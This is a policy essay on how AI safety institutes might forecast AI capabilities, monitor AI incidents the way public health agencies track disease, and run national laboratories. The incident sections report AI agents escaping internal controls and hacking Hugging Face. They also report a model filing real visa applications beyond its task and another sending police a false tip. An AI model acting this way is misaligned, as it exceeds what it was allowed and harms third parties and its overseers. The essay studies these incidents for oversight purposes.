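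Whether an unreliable warning is worth having also depends on what the user can do with it. Suppose that waiting in harbour costs a captain £50 and that going out into a storm does an average of £500 in damage. The captain should wait if the chance of a storm, *p*, satisfies

*p* × £500 > £50,

that is, if it is above 10%. A warning that comes true only one time in three is then well worth heeding. The same warning would be useless to someone for whom a false alarm cost £400.

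Acting on a wrong AI forecast does more harm in some cases than in others. A hospital warned that AI models will soon be much better at hacking can bring forward security repairs that it should make anyway, so it loses little if the forecast is wrong. A government that stops a company from training a model because of a forecast causes a large loss if the forecast is wrong. Forecasts from an immature science can therefore be good enough for the hospital long before they are good enough for the government, provided that the forecaster publishes the error rate.

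### Tornadoes and the fear of panic

American forecasters held back tornado warnings for a different reason. In the 1880s John Finley, an army sergeant, organised more than 2,000 volunteers to report tornadoes and used their reports to issue experimental alerts. According to *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999), the army, which then ran the weather service, banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts because its chief signal officer believed that the fear would do more harm than the tornadoes. The civilian Weather Bureau kept the ban when it took over. One of its directors in Oklahoma claimed that damp storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history.

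The Bureau lifted the ban in 1938, but its forecasters still rarely predicted tornadoes. Then, on 20 March 1948, one struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning and caused more than $10 million in damage. The commanding general told two weather officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, to find out whether anyone could forecast such storms. Five days later they noticed that the weather charts resembled those of 20 March, and they forecast a second tornado. It hit the base that evening and caused $6 million in damage, but nobody was hurt, partly because the staff had prepared.

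A single success may have owed a lot to luck. It mattered because the air force went on forecasting tornadoes and the public found out. By July 1950, the Weather Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer, felt the pressure. He told staff in a circular, *Statements Concerning Tornado Forecasting* (Reichelderfer, 1950), to stop saying that they were not allowed to forecast tornadoes, since no such order existed. But he also asked for a "good probability of verification", which gave cautious forecasters a reason to keep quiet.

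In March 1952 news emerged that military bases in the South had received tornado warnings that the public had not. The Bureau set up its own tornado forecasting unit that month. No tornadoes occurred in the area named in its first bulletin. The second, on 21 March, covered much of an outbreak that killed 204 people, though it missed north-east Arkansas. Corfidi attributes the high death toll partly to poor communications and a lack of disaster planning.

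The officials had some reason to fear panic, since some towns had come close to it after rumours of tornadoes. But rumours spread more easily when no official forecast exists to contradict them. The Bureau also remained reluctant for 14 years after the ban ended, and relented only when another part of the government was visibly doing better. An AI institute that is the only official source of forecasts could withhold a frightening one for years.

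### Scoring a forecast

Finley's work also taught forecasters that when an event is rare, forecasts can be mostly correct and still useless. He reviewed 2,803 forecasts from 1884, each a prediction of "tornado" or "no tornado" for one district, and found that 96.6% were correct. A critic soon pointed out that he would have scored 98.2% by predicting "no tornado" every time.

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a better score for forecasts in the form of probabilities. The forecaster gives each event a probability between 0 and 1. Afterwards, the event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens. The score is

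[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.163.

One event in three happened, so a lazy forecaster who knew only this base rate would have said ⅓ each time and scored

[(⅓ − 1)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)²] / 3 ≈ 0.222.

The first forecaster did about 27% better than the base rate.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *f*, the expected penalty is

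*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the term before it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. An institute that exaggerated a danger to get attention, or played it down to please a minister, would expect a worse score.

But three events are far too few to judge anyone. If the first event had not happened either, the same forecasts would have scored 0.363, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 0.5 every time.

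### Why weather forecasts improved

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

One cause was that countries shared more and better observations. FitzRoy's exchange with Paris grew into a worldwide system that now includes satellites. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the northern, but they almost caught up after 1999, when forecasters learned to make full use of satellite data.

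Another was physics. The air obeys known laws of motion, heat and conservation of mass, so in principle anyone who knows the present state of the atmosphere can calculate the next one. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and works forward in short steps, approximating anything too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. Researchers in Princeton first tried this on an electronic computer in 1950, using simplified equations and past weather observations. Computers could not handle the full equations until the 1970s.

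Small errors in a weather model's starting data grow as the calculation proceeds. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points. If rain falls in 70% of the runs, the chance of rain is roughly 70%.

Finally, weather services around the world compare their forecasts with the weather every day, so they soon know whether a change to a model helped. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a basic advantage over many other sciences. They also judge that the benefits of forecasting far outweigh its costs, though all three worked for public bodies that produce forecasts.

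The physics has turned out to be the easiest part of a weather forecasting service to replace. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body, publishes an archive called ERA5, which reconstructs the world's weather hour by hour back to 1940. Google DeepMind trained an AI model, GraphCast, on part of this archive to predict how one state of the weather tends to follow another, without solving the physical equations. In 2023 the company reported that GraphCast beat the centre's main physical model on most measures.

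The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physical one in February 2025, and the US National Weather Service introduced models based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast that December. Private developers had produced better forecasting methods than the public agencies within a few years, but they needed the public archive of weather data to do it, and their forecasts still start from public observations and are checked against them. An AI institute's test records may likewise stay useful longer than its forecasting methods.

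### AISI's trend reports

AISI has begun to build such a record. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. Success rates on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model has to do things like buy computing power, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. When it published the report, AISI presented the rapid trends as a reason to have testers inside government.

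The most useful figures for a forecaster are AISI's "time horizons" for hacking. AISI estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In the December report, this length was doubling about every eight months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) replaced that estimate with a doubling time of 4.7 months, which AISI had calculated in February from models released since late 2024. By the time AISI published this figure, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially beaten the new trend too. METR's results on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

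The doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can handle matters a great deal to anyone planning ahead. If a model can handle one-hour tasks today and the doubling time is eight months, its successor in two years could handle eight-hour tasks, since 2^(24/8) = 8. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the successor could handle tasks of about 34 hours.

The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, partly because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The reported horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

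AISI also tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. This lag is a rough measure of how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

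The December report carries a warning not to treat it as a forecast, and AISI described its 2026 curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". This caution is reasonable, given how quickly the estimates changed. But it leaves officials and companies to guess what comes next, like the captains in 1868 who were told only that a storm was blowing at Penzance.

AISI could publish forecasts as well as measurements without claiming much more certainty. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 jumped in hacking ability in April 2026. If open models continued to trail by the measured lag, one would match them between August and November. AISI said it could not predict from its result whether this would happen, but it could have published a probability, even one as uncertain as 0.5, and then tested the open models released by the end of November. Twenty such forecasts a year would soon give it a long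 enough record to judge its accuracy.

### No equations and few storms

One objection is that AI has no equivalent of the equations of motion used to forecast the weather. Scaling laws are the nearest thing, but Whittlestone and Clark claimed only that they give a "high-level indication" of what future systems will be able to do. They do not predict when a model will learn to plan an attack on a power station.

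Forecasters gave useful warnings for about a century before computers could solve the full equations, because the same kinds of weather kept coming back. FitzRoy had no usable equations, yet he issued more than 400 storm warnings in the three years that Parliament discussed. Fawbush and Miller mostly compared one set of charts with another. A trend line, by contrast, is reliable only while the process behind it stays the same, and AISI's trend line failed within months.

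The shortage of repeated events is therefore the more serious difficulty. An institute can make and score plenty of forecasts about test scores, prices and the lag of open models. The results would show whether its probabilities are generally sound, but they would be little evidence that it could foresee a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Weather forecasting has a milder version of this problem. Bauer and colleagues note that meteorologists were still developing scores for extreme weather because the data are sparse.

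People can also respond to an AI forecast in ways that change the outcome. A storm warning does not alter the storm, but a government that believes a warning about AI hacking may fix the weaknesses in time to prevent attacks, making the warning look like a false alarm. Developers may treat a forecast as a target to beat. An institute can reduce the first problem by forecasting models' capabilities separately from the resulting harm, because better defences change the harm more than the capabilities.

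A forecasting service also has to get its observations from whoever owns them. Captains gave FitzRoy their weather records freely. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rely on published research and on products that any customer could buy, without access to companies' secrets. A forecaster who followed this rule would often learn of a new model only when it went on sale. *The Closing Window* proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware, with legal protection for whistleblowers. That would give forecasters much better data, but it would require a law, and institutes like AISI depend on voluntary cooperation.

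A forecast also needs someone who will act on it. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no real connection to policymakers. FitzRoy's warnings came back because fishermen, ports and their members of Parliament wanted them. AISI has a similar audience in cybersecurity, where it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on their defences. It is harder to say who would change their plans because of a forecast about AI systems escaping human control.

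## The case for surveillance and emergency response on the model of a public health agency

Public health agencies spend much of their time on harm that is already happening. They collect reports of illness, look for the cause and help to stop the spread. An AI institute on this model would do the same for AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. This work would differ from tests and forecasts, which deal with what AI models could do.

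The case for surveillance and emergency response grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI said that its AI agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Developers then found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

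Several people had already proposed a government system for reporting AI incidents. Castro (2024), in *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, wanted Congress to put the new US AI Safety Institute in charge of it. In Britain, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested that DSIT, the ministry that then housed AISI, start collecting reports centrally. The think tank wanted the system's functions to include investigating major incidents and coordinating urgent responses, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and having an independent board investigate the worst cases.

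The main argument for a central body is that each developer sees only its own incidents. Three companies may each dismiss a strange event as a one-off, while an institute that received all three reports could recognise a common fault.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model if that causes death or injury, for example. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. OpenAI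 then asked California to strengthen the law.

OpenAI also notified the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found no specific requirement for providers of AI systems to report what they learn. A separate code of practice is more demanding for companies with the most powerful general models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) adds that the EU does not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

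The American federal government imposed no general reporting duty on AI companies when Merken and Scarcella surveyed the rules in September. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and other laws cover leaks of personal data. A company that saw alarming behaviour in a test might have had no duty to disclose it if nothing leaked and no customer was injured.

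In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance, released the same week, that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause before restarting a system. NSA (2026) names CAISSI, the American AI institute, among the bodies behind the guidance.

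### How disease surveillance works

Disease surveillance usually starts with a legal duty. Britain's Infectious Disease (Notification) Act of 1889 required doctors to tell the local medical officer about each case of smallpox, cholera and several other diseases. The Act applied at once in London, and other districts could adopt it. A doctor earned two shillings and sixpence for reporting a private patient and risked a fine of forty shillings for failing to report one. Doctors in England still have to report listed diseases, and must do so on suspicion, without waiting for a test result. Laboratories that find the germ must report it separately, so the authorities can still learn of a case if the doctor forgets to report it.

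The agency also needs a case definition, a rule for what counts as a case. In 1993 the CDC widened its definition of AIDS to include people with HIV and a very low count of certain immune cells. The number of reported cases roughly doubled that year, mostly because of the new rule. Anyone who read the totals without knowing about the change would have thought the epidemic had suddenly grown much worse.

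The October guidance supplies a case definition for AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker who tricked the agent. The guidance also defines near-misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

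Hoefer applies the definition to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model, so a purely cyber definition would not have covered the incident.

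Laboratory tests distinguish a disease from others with the same symptoms. In an AI incident, investigators have to establish from logs whether an agent acted on its own, followed a user's instructions or had nothing to do with the event. GovAI therefore wants rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent.

Field investigators look for what cases of a disease have in common. In April 1955, two weeks after the American government licensed the first polio vaccine, a vaccinated baby in Chicago developed paralysis. California reported five more cases the next day. All six children had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, which recalled it a day later at the government's request. Some batches contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The CDC set up a national polio surveillance unit within days.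 Its reports helped to show that the problem lay mainly with Cutter's vaccine, so vaccination could resume.

The Cutter case resembles an AI incident more than most outbreaks do, because the danger came from a private company's new product. The investigators were quick partly because doctors already had to report polio cases and knew which brand of vaccine each child had received. But someone harmed by an AI agent often cannot tell which model was responsible, or even that it was an AI.

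### Cases per mile

Incident counts also need to be compared with how much AI is used. If incidents double while use triples, the average use has become safer. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to apply the methods of disease surveillance to the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from press reports. The database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

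They checked the database against the best official record they could find. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Between 2019 and early 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never listed more than four incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for delays in press coverage did not raise it much. The mileage figures were more useful, because they showed that the cars were driving much further while the number of press-reported incidents stayed about level.

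Press reports are likely to be an even worse guide to what AI agents do inside company networks than to self-driving car crashes, which happen on public streets in front of witnesses. Abraham and colleagues concluded that no formula applied to press reports could show how a risk was developing. They proposed that expert panels interpret the data, as health agencies do when they declare a new phase of an epidemic.

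### Samples that do not depend on who comes forward

In the spring of 2020, Britain's count of COVID-19 cases depended heavily on who could get a test. To avoid this problem, the Office for National Statistics and the University of Oxford began the COVID-19 Infection Survey that April. They invited randomly chosen households in England, mainly from address lists, and later extended the survey to the rest of the United Kingdom. Participants took nose and throat swabs whether or not they felt ill, weekly for the first month and then monthly. By autumn the target was to test 150,000 people in England every fortnight.

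A random sample can give a precise answer even when it is a tiny part of the population. If 2% of a simple random sample of 10,000 people test positive, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The survey's intervals had to be wider than this for a sample of the same size, because people who live together tend to infect one another.

The survey estimated that one person in 50 in England had the virus at the end of 2020, and about one in 13 in late March 2022. It was most useful just after that peak. England stopped offering free tests to most people on 1 April 2022, and the official case count then fell partly because fewer people were testing, while the survey kept measuring in the same way. But it was expensive, and only a minority of the households invited in its later stages took part. Statisticians could correct for age and region, but not for traits they had not recorded, such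 as how cautious people were.

An AI institute could apply the method to a random sample of agent sessions, with reviewers looking for control incidents in each. Suppose that they read *n* sessions and find none. The highest incident rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Even if reviewers found no incidents in 30,000 randomly sampled sessions, the true rate could still be one in 10,000. If customers ran ten million sessions a day, that rate would mean a thousand incidents a day. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare catastrophes, unless reviewers take more sessions from risky settings. The institute would also need access to private conversations, or developers willing to do the sampling under outside supervision.

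Britain's virus sequencing consortium, COG-UK, started in March 2020 with £20 million to look for changes in the COVID-19 virus. It brought together the public health agencies, universities and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics centre. Its members sequenced samples from positive tests and put the results in a shared database. In December, officials were investigating why infections in Kent had kept rising through the November lockdown. The genomes showed that a new variant, later named Alpha, was spreading there. Scientists could trace it back to a sample from 20 September because the consortium had stored the earlier genomes.

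One common COVID-19 test targeted three parts of the virus and failed to detect one of them in Alpha. This accident let officials follow the variant through ordinary test results, without waiting for full genome sequencing. They concluded that it spread much faster than earlier variants, and the government tightened restrictions in London and the south-east on 19 December.

The COVID-19 Genomics UK consortium did not recognise the Alpha variant until about 11 weeks after collecting the first known sample in September 2020. Nobody could have known at the time that this variant mattered. For AI incidents, old logs are the equivalent of stored genomes, because investigators can search them again once they know what to look for.

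### The CDC's first COVID-19 test

The CDC also failed badly in the same pandemic, at a job it had done well before. It designed a test soon after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The test used PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The kit contained chemicals for four reactions:

- N1 and N2, which each looked for a stretch of the new virus's genes;
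- N3, which looked for a stretch shared with related coronaviruses;
- a fourth reaction for a human gene, to confirm that the swab had collected usable material.

It also included a synthetic positive control, which should always react. Laboratories ran a sample without any virus alongside it, which should never react.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the kit on 4 February, and state and local laboratories received it within days. Many saw N3 react without any virus in the tube, and some had trouble with N1. The CDC publicly acknowledged the problem on 12 February. Only a handful of laboratories could use the kit, and the others had to send their samples to Atlanta. They could not just switch to their own tests, because emergency rules required FDA authorisation for those too.

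On 24 February the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let its members make their own tests. Two days later the authorities allowed laboratories to use the kit without N3, and on 29 February the FDA relaxed its rules on other tests. Most laboratories had waited nearly three weeks. By 26 February the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people in the United States, not counting those brought home from abroad.

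CDC scientists published their analysis in 2021. N3 had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick to each other and produce a signal without any virus. N1 was contaminated with synthetic viral material. The CDC had made the first batch in its own facilities, where staff also handled such material. In 2020, lawyers at the health department had already judged contamination likely and pointed to time pressure. According to an internal review obtained by the broadcaster NPR, a final check had indicated that the kits might fail a third of the time, but the CDC shipped them anyway. In a 2023 report, the department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls.

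The CDC's faulty first batch of tests need not have delayed testing by three weeks if other tests had been available. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and approved the first commercial test on 4 February, the same day that the FDA authorised the CDC's kit. An AI institute that develops a tool for confirming incidents should share the design early and let others build competing tools, so that a fault in its own version does not stop everyone from confirming incidents.

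In August 2022 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, announced the results of a wider review and said that in the pandemic "our performance did not reliably meet expectations." The agency had been too slow to release data and had written for other scientists when the public and local officials needed practical advice. It promoted staff largely for publishing papers, which encouraged them to hold back findings until a journal was ready to publish them. Walensky promised to release data earlier and to give more weight to practical results in promotions. An AI institute that hires from universities could easily develop the same habits.

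### The abolition of Public Health England

Britain abolished its equivalent of the CDC during the Covid-19 pandemic. Public Health England, founded in 2013, was responsible for controlling infectious disease and reducing smoking and obesity. On 18 August 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that a new body would take over its work on infectious disease and merge it with the national testing and contact-tracing service. The new body became the UK Health Security Agency in April 2021. Public Health England closed that autumn, and its work on smoking and obesity went mostly to an office inside the health ministry.

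Hancock said that the country needed a body whose only job was to prepare for and respond to threats such as pandemics. He praised Public Health England's science but argued that it had not been built to work on a huge scale. His criticism had some basis. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers heard that the agency could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week, and might be able to raise that to 50.

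The agency had also made an embarrassing mistake in how it defined a COVID-19 death. It counted anyone in England who had ever tested positive and later died, even if they died of something else months afterwards. On 12 August ministers adopted a limit of 28 days after the test, which cut the official British death toll by more than 5,000. Six days later the government announced that it would abolish the agency.

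Critics replied that Public Health England had never had the money or the remit for mass testing. It was part of the health ministry and answered to ministers, who had set its budget and its priorities. Richard Murray of the King's Fund, a health think tank, said it appeared to have been "found guilty without a trial". Others feared that reorganising in a pandemic would distract staff just before winter, and that smoking and obesity would suffer without an agency of their own. (Ministers can lean on health officials in quieter ways too, as they did over BSE, or "mad cow disease".)

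Both sides were partly right about capacity. The agency was too small for the emergency, but its size had been set by the same people who abolished it. An AI institute with a few hundred researchers could also prove too small if ministers expect it to manage a crisis. It would need advance agreements with organisations that have more staff, such as cybersecurity agencies and AI developers.

### Estimating what nobody reported

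Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two lists. Suppose that a government register contains 40 AI incidents and a separate database, compiled from victims' reports, contains 30. Twelve appear in both. The register therefore includes 12 of the 30 incidents in the database, or 40%. If it includes 40% of all incidents as well, the total is

40 / 0.40 = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

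The two lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 are missing from both. The estimate is rough. With an overlap of only 12, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The method depends on the lists being independent. If the people who run the database find many of their incidents in the register, the overlap will be too large. With 24 shared incidents, the estimate would fall to (40 × 30) / 24 = 50, even though the real total was the same. The estimate can also be too high. If companies report incidents inside their own networks and victims report those outside, few will appear on both lists, and an overlap of four would give an estimate of 300.

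Incidents that neither list could contain are a worse problem. If there were another 400 incidents in which an agent did something harmful and no person noticed, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 to help detect biological threats early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It will work alongside the UK Health Security Agency, the animal health agency and the defence ministry's research laboratory.

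The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that the companies are giving resources and services, not cash. Supplying the credits may cost them much less than £200 million. Another £65 million of public money goes to tracking dangerous germs and developing medical countermeasures, and AISI receives £120 million in the same announcement.

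The lab makes sense as a response to AI-enabled biological weapons, because faster detection and better vaccines help against an outbreak whatever caused it, even if AI turns out to add little to the danger. But the lab's first projects do not include collecting reports of AI misuse, so it will not give Britain surveillance of AI itself. It will also depend on companies whose models may contribute to the threat. This dependence matters little when its researchers use a model to design a vaccine, but it would make the lab a poor judge of those companies' models.

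### What companies hide or miss

Surveillance can be useful even when it misses many cases. Sceptics expect the worst incidents to be missing from any register, because companies will hide them or fail to notice them. A British study that followed nearly 7,000 people in 2008 and 2009 estimated that for every case of infectious intestinal disease in the national statistics, there were about 147 in the community. Health officials could still spot outbreaks, since a sudden rise in reports usually meant a rise in illness.

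Reports reliably show whether cases are rising only while the share of cases that people report stays fairly steady, and for AI incidents it does not. After the Hugging Face break-in, developers searched their records and found more incidents, so a graph of reports for 2026 would show a jump even if agents had behaved no worse than before.

Developers may hide incidents because, unlike a doctor who reports smallpox, they may be reporting their own negligence. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and who knew about it would be just as useful to someone suing the company. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbour" arrangements that give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

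American aviation has used a similar bargain since 1976. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for unintentional mistakes if the pilot reported promptly. This arrangement suits AI institutes such as AISI and CAISI, which have no regulatory powers. The protection should not cover deliberate violations, and people harmed by an incident should keep their right to sue.

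A company's failure to notice incidents is harder to fix with incentives than its failure to report them. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A reporting deadline would not have helped during the two months before the company noticed. Anthropic disclosed this case, but disclosed cases cannot show how many others a company has missed or kept quiet. Checking that requires random samples of the company's logs, chosen by someone outside it.

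For open-weight models there may be no company logs to sample, because anyone can run them on their own computers. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Health agencies face a similar problem with unreported infections, which they look for by testing sewage. In 2022 they found poliovirus in London's sewage, although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and offered the city's young children extra vaccine doses. Decoy computers on the internet could serve the same purpose for AI agents, since they record attacks even if no one reports them. They would show that something was spreading, but often not who had released it.

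Someone also has to be able to act on the warning. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfake software. Uber suspended its tests at once after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, because a few identifiable companies ran the cars and needed permits. Nobody could recall deepfake software that thousands of people had already copied. A closed model is more like the cars, since its developer can switch it off. But according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Without those powers, an institute could trace an incident to a particular model within hours and still have to ask the company to switch the model off.

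## The case for a large national laboratory

AI safety institutes mostly test frontier models on the developers' computers, under agreements that the developers can end. Some people want governments to build a much larger, permanent laboratory with hundreds of researchers, its own computers, and enough security for a company to hand over a copy of its model.

Researchers could run better tests if they had a copy of a model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training has set. They could look inside the model for signs of how it reached an answer. They could also retrain it briefly on a dangerous subject to find out whether an ability it seemed to lack was only hidden. But a thief who took the weights would have the whole product and could remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights takes guarded buildings, vetted staff and computers with no connection to the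 internet. Most of that costs the same for one model as for twenty, so it makes sense to pay for it once.

A large laboratory can also employ people with different expertise. Working out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes one person who knows how the weapon works and another who knows how to get the most out of the model. In an emergency, a large laboratory can move people from other projects, which Public Health England was too small to do in 2020.

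Some problems also take longer to solve than any research grant lasts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California began building the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, in 1997. It took until December 2022 for a fusion reaction there to release more energy than the laser had delivered to the target. If alignment research includes problems that take this long, a university group that depends on one grant after another will struggle with them.

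### Sentinel

In June 2023, the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for a British laboratory of this kind in *A New National Purpose*, which gave it the working name Sentinel. Its researchers would develop ways to examine, control and contain the most capable models while devising rules for them. They would stay close enough to the cutting edge to give governments trusted advice, for instance on whether superintelligence was likely within two years. They would also work on kinds of AI that companies were neglecting, especially algorithms that people could interpret and control.

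The argument was partly about power, because companies held nearly all the expertise, and Blair and Hague did not think a government could regulate something it did not understand and could not predict. They set "red lines" for the laboratory: a technical expert in charge, tight information security, and legal freedoms like those of ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. It also needed a lot of money. Their yardstick was the budget of the AI company DeepMind, about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's own AI team, and they thought it better to fund no laboratory than one too small to matter.

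The government adopted part of this proposal. It built AISI out of the taskforce that Blair and Hague had wanted to strengthen, but gave it no special legal freedoms and a budget far smaller than DeepMind's.

### Two American designs

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, has published two designs for the United States. One, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would enlarge the existing institute into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The existing institute had about $10 million in mid-2025. The director would become the President's main adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

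The most expensive item is a computing site with no outside connections, secure against the best hackers a hostile state could employ. It would be small, with 128 to 512 of the most advanced chips, and the institute would borrow time on the Department of Energy's computers for less sensitive work. According to the memo, holding a frontier model's weights without such a site would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

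*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes the other design, a new laboratory that a contractor would run for the Department of Commerce. Federal hiring rules make it hard for the department to recruit AI researchers. A contractor could pay more and would also offer the freedom to publish, which companies often do not. A prototype with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the size of the full version, the memo cites the Software Engineering Institute, a defence laboratory with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The existing institute would oversee the new laboratory.

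Recent laboratories of this type have taken about 18 months to set up. That is quick for a government, but Z.ai took only two months to replace GLM-5.2.

### Bills to involve the Department of Energy

Both designs leave participation by developers largely voluntary. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make it compulsory, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to start a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

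A narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act, followed in July 2026. It would have the national laboratories test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or deceive their operators, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Deseret News (2026) reported that these would include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

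Neither bill looked close to passing in late 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote in mid-September, but *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Speaker of the House had signalled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Wider talks between the parties had also stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

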